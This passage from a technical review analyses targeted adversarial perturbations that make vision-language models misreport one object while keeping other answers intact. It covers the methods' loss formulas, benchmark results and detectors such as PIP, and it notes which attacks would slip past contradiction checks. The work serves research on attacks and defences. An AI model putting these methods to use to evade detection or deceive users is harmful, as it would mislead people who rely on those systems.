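Mahmood and Elhamifar found that the gradients of the two losses often point in nearly opposite directions. They suspect the classifier has learned spurious links between labels. If most bicycles in the training pictures had riders, the classifier may use the same evidence for "bicycle" and "person". With the added loss, the attacker then has to weaken that evidence for one label and strengthen it for the other.

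GMLA removes from each step the part that would change $L_K$. If $s$ contains the signs of the target's gradient and $u$ is the gradient of $L_K$, the step is proportional to

$$s - \frac{u \cdot s}{\|u\|^2}\, u$$

In the earlier four-pixel example, $s = (1, 1, 1, -1)$ and the weights for the unrelated answer are $u = (2, 1, 2, -3)$. The formula gives $(0.11, 0.56, 0.11, 0.33)$, which becomes $(0.2, 1, 0.2, 0.6)$ when scaled up to the budget of 1. The target score rises by 2.4, while the unrelated score stays the same. The best attack under the same restriction gains 4.5, so a single projected step achieves a little over half of that gain. The full attack takes many steps and may do better.

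The constraint fixes only the total loss over the labels to keep, so one label's loss can rise if another's falls. This may be one reason GMLA still flips 2 to 3 percent of the unrelated labels on Pascal VOC.

Some labels outside the target should change. If an attack removes "bicycle" from a picture with no other vehicle but leaves "vehicle" in place, the output contradicts itself. GMLA uses WordNet, a database of relations between words, to find such labels and add them to the target set. Against ML-GCN on Pascal VOC, the attack with the added loss changed the target in 99.9 percent of images, but its output was consistent in only 68.9 percent, compared with 99.4 percent for GMLA. A preservation term for a VLM has the same problem with questions such as whether the picture contains fruit, since the answer may need to change with the target.

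Controlling every label at once is possible, at least for an attacker who has the classifier. *JMA* (2024) reports a test in which the attack had to switch off all the labels in a picture, about three on average, without switching any others on. Mahmood and Elhamifar's semantic-aware method fully succeeded in 48 percent of cases, and JMA in all of them. How much the two aims conflict therefore depends partly on the attack method.

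### An edited picture as the target

Replace-then-Perturb, the method of Jang and colleagues, does without a list of labels by constructing a picture of the desired result. A segmentation model finds the apple from a text description and produces a mask. An inpainting model, which fills gaps in images, then paints a baseball into the hole. Finally, the attacker perturbs the original picture $x$ so that its patch tokens match those of the edited picture:

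$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \| E(x+\delta) - E(x_{\text{edit}}) \|$$

$E$ gives the patch tokens without the CLS token. This loss has no separate preservation term because the edited picture already contains the books and the pencils. If the perturbation distorts the tokens over the pencils, the distance to the edited picture grows. The target also includes the effect a real baseball would have on the tokens around it.

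Matching patch by patch does not by itself protect unrelated content. Replace-then-Perturb also needs a target picture with the same background as the original. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) likewise aligns each visual token with the target token at the same position, but does so to replace the source image's meaning. It reports that a budget of 4 is enough for this when the attacker has the model.

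Jang and colleagues then add a contrastive loss:

$$\| E(x+\delta) - E(x_{\text{edit}}) \| - \mu \, \| E(x+\delta) - E(x) \|, \qquad \mu = 0.3$$

The second part rewards distance from the original. At every step, the attack also rotates, flips or resizes the two reference pictures at random and applies the same transformation to the attacked picture's grid of features. The formula leaves out these transformations.

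The second part can work against the background. Let $d_e$ be the current distance to the edited picture and $d_o$ the distance to the original. Where the two pictures have the same background token, and leaving the transformations aside, the loss pulls a displaced token back with a strength proportional to

$$\frac{1}{d_e} - \frac{\mu}{d_o}$$

If $d_e$ is 10 and $d_o$ is 2, this is $0.10 - 0.15 = -0.05$, so the loss pushes the background token further away. Once both distances are 6, it is $0.17 - 0.05 = 0.12$, and the token moves back towards its original value. The loss protects the background only while $d_o$ is more than 0.3 times $d_e$. Applying the second part only to the patches under the mask, which the attacker already has, would avoid this.

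The results fit this analysis, though only weakly. On questions whose answers should stay the same, replacement alone had the best average rank (1.24), ahead of the contrastive version (1.29) and an attack on the summary vector (1.35). Jang and colleagues attribute the contrastive version's slightly worse result to the loss function.

The table gives the TA-VLM scores for LLaVA 1.5, which appear to cover only the questions whose answers should change. The scores are based on a BLEU comparison of answers, which counts shared words and phrases, and a majority vote over the five reference models.

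| Budget | Summary vector | Replacement alone | Replacement with contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.435 | 0.383 | 0.457 |
| 8 | 0.553 | 0.505 | 0.649 |
| 16 | 0.607 | 0.625 | 0.768 |
| 32 | 0.633 | 0.669 | 0.772 |
| 64 | 0.623 | 0.683 | 0.794 |

At a budget of 16, the contrastive version scores 0.161 higher than the summary-vector attack, which is about 80 more successes on 499 questions and more than five standard errors. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, even if answers about the same picture were moderately correlated. Replacement alone gains only nine questions over the summary-vector attack at this budget, well within sampling error, and it does worse at budgets of 4 and 8. Matching hundreds of patch tokens with a small perturbation is harder than matching one vector.

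Most of the improvement therefore comes from how the attack optimises rather than from the edited picture. Results with other optimisers support this reading. With the same edited pictures and a budget of 16, two standard methods, NI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM, scored 0.391 and 0.671. Jang and colleagues did not test the random transformations and the second part of the loss separately, so either could explain the gain.

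### When the edited picture is wrong

Replace-then-Perturb copies any mistake in the edited picture. A mask that is too small may leave the apple's stem sticking out of the baseball, and one that is too large may remove the corner of a book, which the inpainting model then has to replace with a generated one. A text description can also select too much, such as both apples in a picture that contains two. The inpainting model might add a glove beside the baseball because the two often appear together. The attack can't distinguish the glove from the intended change, so it tries to make the VLM report both.

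The score would not detect such errors, because its reference answers come from an edited picture that appears to be the same one the attack uses as its target. If the glove is in that picture, an answer that mentions a glove can count as a success. This arrangement also favours Replace-then-Perturb over the summary-vector attack, which targets a text rather than the edited picture.

An evaluator could measure these errors by asking the unrelated questions about the edited picture before computing any perturbation. Suppose 6 of 100 answers change after the edit and 15 change after the attack. The perturbation must then have caused at least 9 of the 15 changes, and the edit may have caused the rest.

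### Holding most query outputs in place

Cao and colleagues protect unrelated content through the Q-Former's query outputs. Their basic attack, IPGA, uses a surrogate made of a vision encoder and a Q-Former from an early stage of training, before its developers connect it to a language model. At that stage, the Q-Former has learned to match images with text and to generate text from them. IPGA adds up three losses based on these tasks:

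$$L_{\text{Q-Former}} = L_{\text{ITC}} + L_{\text{ITG}} + L_{\text{ITM}}$$

$L_{\text{ITC}}$ falls as the query output closest to the target text becomes more similar to it. $L_{\text{ITG}}$ falls as the Q-Former becomes more likely to generate the target text, and $L_{\text{ITM}}$ falls as its classifier assigns a higher probability that the image and the target text belong together. All three also push the image away from the original text. In $L_{\text{ITC}}$ and $L_{\text{ITG}}$, this push stops once the target text fits the image better than the original text does.

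IPGA-R adds a penalty that Cao and colleagues call residual query alignment. At every step, the attack ranks the 32 query outputs by their cosine similarity to the target text. The three closest can move freely, and the attack pays for any movement of the other 29:

$$L_{\text{IPGA-R}} = L_{\text{IPGA}} + \lambda \sum_{i \in R} \| q_i^{\text{adv}} - q_i^{\text{clean}} \|^2, \qquad \lambda = 0.0001$$

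$R$ is the set of 29 residual queries, and $q_i^{\text{adv}}$ and $q_i^{\text{clean}}$ are the outputs of query $i$ for the attacked and the original image. Squaring the distances penalizes a large change in one output more than small changes in many outputs. Moving one output by 10 adds 100 to the sum, whereas moving ten outputs by 1 each adds only 10. Because $\lambda$ is small, a sum of 10,000 adds only 1 to the loss. It's hard to say how strict that is without knowing the typical length of the outputs, which the paper omits.

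The penalty competes with the rest of the loss, as in the multi-label attacks. $L_{\text{ITG}}$ and $L_{\text{ITM}}$ use all 32 outputs, so their gradients also act on the 29 that the penalty is meant to keep fixed.

Another weakness is that the ranking uses the target text rather than the object under attack. Suppose the attacker wants a brown house to become red in a picture that also contains a red car. The outputs closest to "red" may describe the car, in which case the attack would leave those outputs free to change and penalise changes to the outputs that describe the house. A longer target text that names the house should reduce this risk. Repeating the ranking at every step can correct a poor ranking, but any output that drops out of the top three is then pulled back towards its clean value.

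In the one example that Cao and colleagues illustrate in detail, a brown house becomes red. The highest similarity between any query output and "red" rises from 0.179 to 0.363 under IPGA and to 0.356 under IPGA-R, so the penalty barely weakens the effect on the target. The attention for "red" is also more tightly confined to the house under IPGA-R.

Anyone who wants to reproduce the method has to resolve an inconsistency in the paper. The full formula for IPGA is

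$$L_{\text{IPGA}} = \alpha \, L_{\text{Q-Former}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{Encoder}}$$

where $L_{\text{Encoder}}$ compares the summary vectors of image and text. The description of the method sets $\alpha$ to 1 for fine-grained attacks, while the experimental settings give it as 0. Both passages say that only the Q-Former loss remains, and only a value of 1 achieves that in the printed formula. With a value of 0, IPGA would become an attack on the summary vector. The 0 is probably a slip, but the code might define $\alpha$ the other way round. In that case, the value of 0.25 reported for global attacks would give the Q-Former three quarters of the weight instead of one quarter.

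### Results on the five open models

The table gives the results of both attacks on the GQA test, in percent. The last column is the gain in CleanACC divided by its standard error, assuming the two results are independent.

| Model | ASR: IPGA | ASR: IPGA-R | CleanACC: IPGA | CleanACC: IPGA-R | Gain in CleanACC | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 83.00 | 83.29 | 80.56 | 85.16 | 4.60 | 2.8 |
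| InstructBLIP | 83.19 | 85.82 | 80.47 | 86.01 | 5.54 | 3.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 66.57 | 66.85 | 70.80 | 74.18 | 3.38 | 1.7 |
| LLaVA | 66.29 | 65.45 | 74.74 | 76.71 | 1.97 | 1.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 53.90 | 52.39 | 82.25 | 83.44 | 1.19 | 0.7 |

The gains on BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP clearly exceed sampling error. The other three are less certain, although a paired comparison could settle them. On MiniGPT-4, IPGA-R leaves 36 more answers correct, which would be significant if fewer than about 340 answers were correct under only one of the two attacks. If the attacks' errors were unrelated, about 425 answers would be correct under only one attack, but the attacks share their targets and most of their loss, so the real number is probably much lower and the gain is probably real. The gains on LLaVA (21 answers) and LLaVA-NeXT (about 13) could easily be chance, because they would be significant only if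 fewer than about 115 and 44 answers, respectively, were correct under only one attack.

CleanACC rises on all five models, but the results aren't five independent tests. BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 use the same type of vision encoder, and LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT use another. Since the surrogate depends on the encoder, the five results may come from only two sets of attacked images.

None of the changes in attack success rate exceeds two standard errors. The largest, a rise of 2.6 points on InstructBLIP, is 1.7 standard errors. The drop on LLaVA-NeXT, from 53.90 to 52.39 percent, is 16 images, or 0.7 standard errors. So there is no good evidence that the penalty weakens or strengthens the attack on the target.

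On BLIP-2, IPGA-R must have both produced the attacker's answer and left the unrelated answer correct on at least 68.45 percent of images, since the two averages give $83.29 + 85.16 - 100 = 68.45$. Chain of Attack can't have done both on more than 60.9 percent, so IPGA-R did both more often. The same is true on InstructBLIP, where the minimum for IPGA-R is 71.8 percent and the maximum for Chain of Attack is 70.1 percent. On the other three models the ranges overlap, so the averages don't show which attack did both more often.

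The penalty seems to help more on the three models with a Q-Former. Their average gain is 4.5 points, compared with 1.6 points for LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT, which use linear projectors. This makes sense because many changes to the patch tokens leave the Q-Former's outputs nearly the same, so the penalty doesn't prevent them, but a linear projector passes them on to the language model.

### The Q-Former and the penalty

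IPGA-R differs from earlier attacks in using a Q-Former as part of the surrogate and in penalising changes to most of the query outputs. Comparing IPGA with IPGA-R isolates the effect of the penalty. The Q-Former's contribution is harder to isolate and depends heavily on which earlier attack is the baseline. The table shows CleanACC gains in percentage points.

| Model | IPGA over Chain of Attack | IPGA over MF-it | IPGA-R over IPGA |
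|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 19.6 | 10.2 | 4.6 |
| InstructBLIP | 10.3 | 0.2 | 5.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| LLaVA | 10.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 8.3 | 3.9 | 1.2 |

Switching to IPGA accounts for most of the improvement over Chain of Attack on every model. But Chain of Attack also has a very different objective, so the two attacks differ in much more than the surrogate.

MF-it is a closer match because it also steers the image towards a target text, using only the encoders' summary vectors. IPGA preserves practically no more than MF-it on InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, but its ASR is 24, 8 and 19 points higher. The Q-Former losses thus allow a much more successful attack with about the same collateral damage. Nearly all the reduction in damage on these three models comes from the penalty. BLIP-2 is the main exception, where IPGA improves both scores by at least 10 points.

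Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Q-Former, because IPGA also trains against the original text and uses the generation and matching losses, while MF-it does neither. Running IPGA with only $L_{\text{ITC}}$ and without the push away from the original text would come closer. Cao and colleagues tested the three losses separately, but only in global attacks, where the generation loss mattered most. They don't report CleanACC for those runs.

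The penalty is fairly cheap. It raises the average time per image from 61 to 73 seconds, still less than Chain of Attack needs.

### How many queries to leave free

Cao and colleagues also tested 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 free queries on BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4. At every setting, IPGA-R had a higher CleanACC than IPGA on both models. CleanACC fell as the number of free queries grew. This is expected, because freeing all 32 would remove the penalty and turn IPGA-R back into IPGA.

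ASR was highest with three free queries, which Cao and colleagues chose as the best compromise. The evidence for exactly three is weak. On BLIP-2, IPGA-R with three free queries reached the target on only three more images than IPGA, which has no penalty, and differences between neighbouring settings could easily be as small. An attacker who cared most about preserving unrelated answers would do better with one free query, where CleanACC was highest.

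The paper has no corresponding test of $\lambda$, which controls the trade-off more directly. In the pedestrian attack, varying the weight showed that the first gains reduced the attack's success much less than the last ones did. A similar curve for IPGA-R would show whether a stronger penalty could protect more answers before ASR began to fall. Another useful test would be to penalise 29 randomly chosen queries. If that preserved as many answers, the benefit would come from restraining the perturbation in general rather than from identifying which queries describe the target.

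## Restricting the attack to the features of one object or region

IPGA-R penalises changes to content outside the target. V-Attack, which Nie and colleagues released in November 2025 and published at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, instead leaves that content out of the loss. It picks out the features that match the object under attack and optimises only those. Turning the pencils into baseballs therefore doesn't improve the attacker's loss, though it can when the loss covers the whole image. V-Attack doesn't penalise changes to the pencils either, so they can still change.

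### How V-Attack selects features

V-Attack takes the value features of the last attention layer in each surrogate encoder, one vector $v_i$ per patch, because they match words for local objects better than the patch tokens do. It then refines them with another round of attention, in which the value features serve as queries, keys and values:

$$\tilde v_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(v_i \cdot v_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_l \exp(v_i \cdot v_l/\sqrt d)}$$

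Patches with similar values tend to give each other more weight, so the apple's patches should mainly reinforce each other. This step still mixes patches somewhat, although Nie and colleagues chose value features to avoid such mixing.

Next, V-Attack computes the cosine similarity $s_i$ between each refined feature and the source word, such as "apple". It selects every patch above the midpoint of the range:

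$$\tau = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\max_i s_i(t_s) + \min_i s_i(t_s)\big), \qquad I = \{\, i : s_i(t_s) > \tau \,\}$$

The attacker then maximises

$$L = \sum_k \sum_{i \in I_k} \big[\, s_i^{(k)}(t_t) - s_i^{(k)}(t_s) \,\big]$$

where $t_s$ is the source word, $t_t$ the target word, and $k$ runs over the surrogates.

The following table uses invented similarities for five patches, and supposes that the drawing in the picture shows a pear.

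| Patch | Similarity to "apple" at the start | Selected | Similarity later in the attack | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the apple | 0.30 | Yes | 0.12 | Yes |
| Edge of the apple | 0.22 | Yes | 0.09 | No |
| Drawing of a pear | 0.17 | No | 0.17 | Yes |
| Pencils | 0.08 | No | 0.08 | No |
| Books | 0.06 | No | 0.06 | No |

At the start, the threshold is $(0.30 + 0.06)/2 = 0.18$, so V-Attack selects only the two apple patches. If their similarities to "baseball" are 0.12 and 0.10, the loss is $(0.12 - 0.30) + (0.10 - 0.22) = -0.30$, which the attack is designed to raise.

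V-Attack recomputes the selection at every step, which could cause collateral damage. Once the apple patches look less like an apple, the threshold falls to $(0.17 + 0.06)/2 = 0.115$. The drawing now exceeds it, so the attack starts to turn the drawing into a baseball too. An attacker could prevent this by choosing the patches once, on the original image. Nie and colleagues don't report how often the selection drifts.

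A single extreme value can also shift the threshold. If the books had a similarity of −0.02 instead of 0.06, the threshold would start at 0.14 and V-Attack would select the drawing from the beginning.

Each step uses a random crop covering 75 to 100 percent of the picture. If the crop cuts off the apple, the rule still selects the patches that look most like one. When Nie and colleagues allowed crops as small as 10 percent of the picture, the question score on DeepSeek-VL fell from 0.636 to 0.566. This may be partly because more crops left out the object, though small crops could also hurt the attack in other ways.

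### Scores on the attacked object

The main test compares V-Attack with M-Attack on 300 photographs from COCO, a standard image collection. Both attacks used the same three CLIP surrogates and a budget of 16. The scores give half credit to partial cases.

| Model | Captions: M-Attack | Captions: V-Attack | Questions: M-Attack | Questions: V-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.370 | 0.504 | 0.363 | 0.453 |
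| InternVL | 0.405 | 0.536 | 0.409 | 0.555 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.483 | 0.560 | 0.398 | 0.636 |
| GPT-4o | 0.544 | 0.668 | 0.475 | 0.597 |
| Average | 0.450 | 0.567 | 0.411 | 0.560 |

V-Attack scores higher on every model and both tasks. Nie and colleagues report an average improvement of 36 percent over the best earlier attacks, which matches the relative gain on questions, but the gain on captions is 26 percent. M-Attack was also at a disadvantage because its designers built it to replace the content of a whole image.

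Two ablations help explain the gain. Without the selection step, the question score on DeepSeek-VL fell from 0.636 to 0.463. This drop would be about four standard errors even if the three answers about each image were perfectly correlated, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Without the refinement by self-attention, the question score fell to 0.521, but the caption score hardly changed. The otherwise identical attack on patch features also did worse than the full method.

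The attack's success also depends on the surrogate. When Nie and colleagues used only LLaVA's own encoder as the surrogate, the caption score rose to 0.554 on LLaVA but was 0.210 on DeepSeek-VL. Changing selected features in one encoder may therefore have little effect on a model that uses a different encoder. In this single-surrogate setting, attacking the value features of the last four layers instead of only the last raised the caption score on InternVL from 0.283 to 0.465.

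### Better targeting or less damage

These results show that V-Attack is better at changing the chosen object, but the scores cover only that object, so they aren't evidence that it does less damage elsewhere.

There are two reasons to expect that selecting features will do less damage to the rest of the image. The attack's objective no longer favors making the pencils and the books resemble a baseball. An attack that changes the object more efficiently may also need a smaller budget, which is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, V-Attack averaged a caption score of 0.32 across three open models with a budget of 8. An attack on all the patch features, with the same surrogates and cropping, averaged 0.35 with a budget of 16. An attacker who selects features could therefore halve the budget and lose only a little success.

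Although V-Attack targets selected features, it can still alter pixels anywhere in the image, and its perturbation was on average only about 6 percent smaller than M-Attack's. If these changes disturb the pencils' features, the attack's objective does not penalize that.

A comparison on the GQA questions would settle this. An evaluator could run V-Attack with and without the selection step, stop each run when the surrogate reaches the same score for the target, and count how many of the victim model's answers to unrelated questions stay the same. Stopping at the same score matters because an attack that barely changes the object would probably also change fewer of the other answers.

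### Hiding a region from the model

VIP, the privacy method by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, selects by position instead of by word. The user draws a box around the part of the photograph to hide, and the attack reduces how much the patches inside it contribute to the encoder's attention layers. A patch $j$ contributes $a_{ij} v_j$ to the output for patch $i$, so VIP lowers both factors:

$$\min_\delta \; \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_h \sum_{j \in R} \Big( \sum_i a_{ij}^{(l,h)} + \lambda_v \, \| v_j^{(l,h)} \| \Big)$$

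$R$ is the set of patches in the box. $l$ indexes the first $L$ layers, and $h$ indexes the attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention step within a layer. The weight $\lambda_v$ is 1 in the main experiments.

Hiding the apple changes the pencils' features even if the perturbation doesn't touch the pencils' pixels. In the earlier two-patch example, the pencil patch had a weight of 0.3 on the apple, whose value was 2, and 0.7 on itself, with a value of 5, for an output of 4.1. Suppose VIP lowers the weight on the apple to 0.05 and the apple's value to 0.5. The apple's contribution falls from 0.6 to 0.025. But the weights must still add up to 1, so the pencil patch's weight on itself rises to 0.95, and its output rises to 4.775. Some of this change is desirable, because the old output contained information about the apple.

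Brachemi Meftah and colleagues describe their aim as a trade-off between hiding the region and keeping the model's other output the same, but the loss they optimise contains only the hiding part. Like V-Attack, VIP tries to preserve the other output through its choice of what to attack.

They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the models had correctly detected the object in the box. After the attack, they asked the models whether the picture contained that object, and compared the models' captions from before and after. The baseline, PRM, is an earlier attack that disrupts patch features, and they limited it to patches in the box. Caption similarity is the cosine similarity from SBERT, one of three sentence encoders.

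| Model | Attack | Object still detected | Caption similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | PRM | 17.1% | 0.375 |
| LLaVA | VIP, attention only | 7.0% | 0.467 |
| LLaVA | VIP | 1.7% | 0.510 |
| InstructBLIP | PRM | 34.1% | 0.147 |
| InstructBLIP | VIP, attention only | 28.6% | 0.197 |
| InstructBLIP | VIP | 10.5% | 0.302 |
| BLIP-2 | PRM | 19.6% | 0.114 |
| BLIP-2 | VIP, attention only | 14.1% | 0.183 |
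| BLIP-2 | VIP | 6.1% | 0.302 |

VIP hides the object more often than PRM and keeps the captions closer to the originals. Only PRM had a perturbation budget in this comparison, but it did worse than VIP on both measures even without one.

The evidence that the rest of the picture survives is much weaker. A similarity of 0.302 is low, but the attack may not have damaged the background. The hidden region covered 62 to 63 percent of the picture on average, so a caption that correctly left it out would differ a lot from the original caption. To tell whether the background was also damaged, an evaluator could paint over the region, caption the edited picture and use that caption as the reference. Asking about objects outside the region would be more direct. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues show some answers to other questions but don't report their accuracy.

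High caption similarity can also mean that the attack hid too little. Lowering only the value vectors on LLaVA raised similarity to 0.732, but the model still detected the object in 58.3 percent of pictures. In the inspected captions, LLaVA had often replaced the hidden object with something related, such as another bird in place of a hen. These substitutions kept the captions similar but revealed much of what the user wanted to hide.

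The detection test can't distinguish a model that has lost the object from one that answers "no" to every question. The attack stops once the model no longer detects the object. If that check uses the same question as the final test, the reported rates may overstate how often the object stays hidden when the model is asked other questions.

How many layers to attack depends on the model. On BLIP-2, VIP left 6.1 percent of objects detectable when it attacked the first 24 layers and 65.4 percent when it attacked 32. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues suggest this is because tokens in later layers no longer correspond to particular patches. They found that tokens in the earlier layers attend mostly to themselves and their neighbours, a pattern that fades after layer 24. But with 32 layers, the attacked images were almost identical to the originals and the attack took about half as long, so the optimisation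 may have stopped too early.

VIP needs the victim model's vision encoder, so these results don't show that it would protect a photograph from a model whose encoder is secret. It took about one to four minutes per image. The perturbation is easier to see in uniform areas. With a budget of 20, more than twice what Cao and colleagues allowed in the GQA test, BLIP-2 still detected 30.8 percent of the objects and InstructBLIP 39.6 percent. Caption similarity was no higher than without a budget.

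### Concentrating the perturbation on salient regions

V-Attack and VIP restrict which features the loss covers, but an attacker can also restrict where the perturbation goes. Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026) do this with SAGA, an attack presented in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*. SAGA has an open VLM describe the picture and records the attention from the generated words to each patch. It starts with the regions that receive the most attention and moves on to others in ten stages, changing only the pixels in the current region at each step.

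By the last stage every patch is eligible, so SAGA mainly determines the order in which the picture is altered. With a budget of 16, its average change per pixel value was 15 percent smaller than M-Attack's, and its success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash was 52 percent, compared with 36 percent for M-Attack. But SAGA is a global attack, and its success rate depends only on how closely the caption matches the target text. Kwak and colleagues also measured how far each attack moved the image's features in CLIP. The average distance was 0.485 for SAGA and 0.492 for M-Attack, a tiny difference. A single distance for the whole image also can't separate the intended change from collateral damage.

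Restricting SAGA to the initial region lowered its average success rate over four models from about 50 percent to 35 percent. Kwak and colleagues argue that the other regions continue to support the original meaning of the image. An attacker trying to change only one object would want this, so the lower success rate is not evidence against using local perturbations for that purpose.

Their analysis of attention is more informative about unrelated content. They attacked only the tenth of the picture that received the most attention, and measured how the attention of Qwen3-VL-8B shifted. If the attack leaves the raw attention scores of the other patches unchanged, all of those patches gain in the same proportion:

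$$a_j' = a_j \Big( 1 + \frac{\Delta}{1-m} \Big)$$

Here $m$ is the attacked region's original share of the attention and $\Delta$ is the share it loses. Their averages imply that the region's share fell from about 39 to 20 percent, so the formula predicts a 32 percent rise in attention to every other patch. Attention actually rose by 43 percent for the next most salient tenth and by 28 percent for the rest of the picture. A local perturbation can therefore change how the model weighs the whole picture. This doesn't show that the model's answers about the other objects get worse, since those objects now receive more attention.

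Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, divide the perturbation budget unevenly. They generate a caption, find the regions that best match it, and let each pixel change by up to

$$\epsilon_p = r\epsilon + \frac{M_p}{\sum_q M_q}\,(1-r)\,\epsilon N$$

where $M_p$ is the relevance of pixel $p$ to the caption, $N$ is the number of pixels, and $r$ is the share of the budget spread evenly. Suppose the average budget $\epsilon$ is 8, $r$ is 0.5, and a tenth of the picture is equally relevant while the rest has no relevance at all. The background can then change by 4 and the relevant tenth by 44. The background receives less of the perturbation but is not protected. It also makes little sense to compare this $\epsilon$ with an ordinary maximum-norm budget of 8, because it limits the average and not the largest change.

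This attack is untargeted, and Zhang and colleagues define success as any output other than the correct one. Collateral damage has no meaning under that definition, because damage to any part of the answer counts as success. So neither attack's success measure shows whether concentrating the perturbation preserves unrelated answers.

Zhang and colleagues provide evidence on how to choose a region. They compared the 20 percent of patches that different models treated as most important, measuring overlap as the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either. Two random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.11. LLaVA's set overlapped with a CLIP encoder's by 0.112, no more than chance, and with the set from a caption-based CLIP map by 0.223. Text is therefore probably a better guide than the encoder's attention when the attacker cannot inspect the victim model, which supports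 V-Attack's use of the source word. However, a region chosen from text could still miss many of the patches that matter to the victim.

### Selecting features and constraining them

Selecting only the target's features removes the reward for changing other content but does not penalise those changes. Constraining the other features adds a penalty. Suppose perturbation A moves the apple's features 4 units towards "baseball" and the pencils' features 3 units, while perturbation B moves them 3.5 and 0.5 units. A scores higher if only the apple's features count. If 0.1 times the squared movement of the pencils' features is subtracted, A scores $4 - 0.9 = 3.1$ and B scores $3.5 - 0.025 = 3.475$, so the attacker chooses B.

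The two approaches also fail in different ways. IPGA-R ranks query outputs by the target text, so it may free the outputs for the wrong object, like the red car in the earlier example. V-Attack avoids this problem by searching for the source word, but it can't separate two objects that match the same word. VIP's box can separate them, but it also includes any background inside the rectangle.

An attacker could combine the approaches by subtracting a penalty from V-Attack's objective:

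$$L - \lambda \sum_k \sum_{i \notin I_k} \big\| v_i^{(k),\text{adv}} - v_i^{(k),\text{clean}} \big\|^2$$

V-Attack already computes all the value features, so the penalty would add little computation. It would help only if the attacker fixed the selection of patches at the start. Otherwise, a patch that V-Attack later selected by mistake, such as the drawing of a pear, would be exempt from the penalty while the attack was altering it.

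Neither Cao and colleagues nor Nie and colleagues compared IPGA-R with V-Attack, so the published results can't show which approach preserves more unrelated content. There is direct evidence that constraints reduce collateral damage. The evidence for selection is indirect, consisting of a plausible mechanism and better control of the target.

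## What the damage means for detection and defence

An evaluator can compare a model's answers about the original and attacked images, but a defender usually has only the attacked image and doesn't know the right answers. Collateral damage can therefore reveal an attack to the defender only if it causes errors they can recognise without the original.

### Looking for contradictions

A defender can ask a model several questions about one picture and look for contradictions, such as one answer that the table is empty and another that three books lie on it. But an attack that changed the whole scene consistently would produce no contradictions, and a model can also fit the attacker's content into the original scene without contradicting itself. Cao and colleagues show a global attack on GPT-4 whose target was a dog lying on a bed. The model described the original mosaic-tiled bench with its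 red cushion, and added a small dog curled up on the cushion.

Asking a second model the same questions can expose such errors, unless the perturbation also fools that model. Suppose two models disagree on 10 percent of questions about ordinary pictures, and the defender asks five questions about content unrelated to the target. The table uses the share of BLIP-2's answers about unrelated content that each attack spoiled in the GQA test. It assumes that errors are independent and that every spoiled answer causes a disagreement.

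| Image | Disagreement per question | At least one in five | At least two in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not attacked, or attacked without collateral damage | 10% | 41% | 8% |
| Attacked with IPGA-R | 23% | 74% | 33% |
| Attacked with Chain of Attack | 45% | 95% | 75% |

If the defender raises an alarm at two disagreements, the check catches three quarters of the Chain of Attack images but only a third of the IPGA-R images, because IPGA-R protects most of the query outputs. The check would be useless against a perfectly precise attack, which would raise an alarm only as often as an ordinary picture does. Damage is also harder to detect when it is concentrated in fewer images. If each attack spoiled either all five answers about an image or none, detection would fall to 44 percent for Chain of Attack and 22 percent for IPGA-R.

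The defender can avoid this weakness by asking the second model the user's own question, because even a precise attack has to change that answer. The two models should have different vision encoders. When V-Attack was computed on LLaVA's encoder alone, it worked much less well on DeepSeek-VL, so DeepSeek-VL as the second model would often have disagreed about the target.

Jang and colleagues write that question-based methods can detect attacks on the summary vector, because those attacks handle specific objects poorly. They cite *MART* for this, but judging by its title, that paper is about automated red-teaming of language models, so the citation is probably a mistake. They also didn't test their own attack against any defence, so they provide no evidence that preserving the rest of the scene helps an attack escape detection.

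### Reading attention instead of answers

*PIP* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that does use questions. It puts an irrelevant question to the model, such as "Is there a clock?", and ignores the answer. It records the attention from the first generated word to each of the 32 image tokens in each of the language model's 32 layers, keeping the largest value across the attention heads. A linear classifier then uses these 1,024 numbers to predict whether the image has been attacked. The researchers trained the classifier on 5,000 photographs from COCO and an attacked copy of each, made with a budget of 8.

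The table shows how the detector performed on InstructBLIP against untargeted attacks through the whole model. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Test photographs | Alarm rule | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | One question | 96.5% | 1.0% |
| COCO | Two of three questions | 96.8% | 1.2% |
| ImageNet | One question | 93.8% | 10.0% |
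| ImageNet | All three questions | 90.3% | 5.7% |

Zhang and colleagues also report a false-alarm rate of 10 percent on COCO when the attack targets only the vision encoder, and attribute it to the difference between the training and test attacks. That explanation can't be right if the clean photographs are the same, because false alarms come only from clean images. Every figure in that row matches the corresponding ImageNet row, so the 10 percent may be a copying error. The other results suggest that false alarms depend on the type of photograph. With a different attack method, C&W, the rates were again 1 percent on COCO and 10 percent on ImageNet.

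Even a 5.7 percent false-alarm rate is high when attacks are rare. If one image in a thousand is attacked, the detector would raise about 57 false alarms for each real attack.

PIP doesn't rely on wrong answers, so it might still detect a precise attack. But Zhang and colleagues trained its classifier on untargeted attacks, which may disturb attention far more than a precise attack would. IPGA-R in particular might weaken the signal, because it keeps 29 of the 32 query outputs close to their original values, and the image tokens PIP monitors come from those outputs. Attacks with smaller perturbation budgets are also harder to detect. On COCO, PIP's detection rate fell to 82.8 percent at a budget of 4 and 38.2 percent at a budget of 2.

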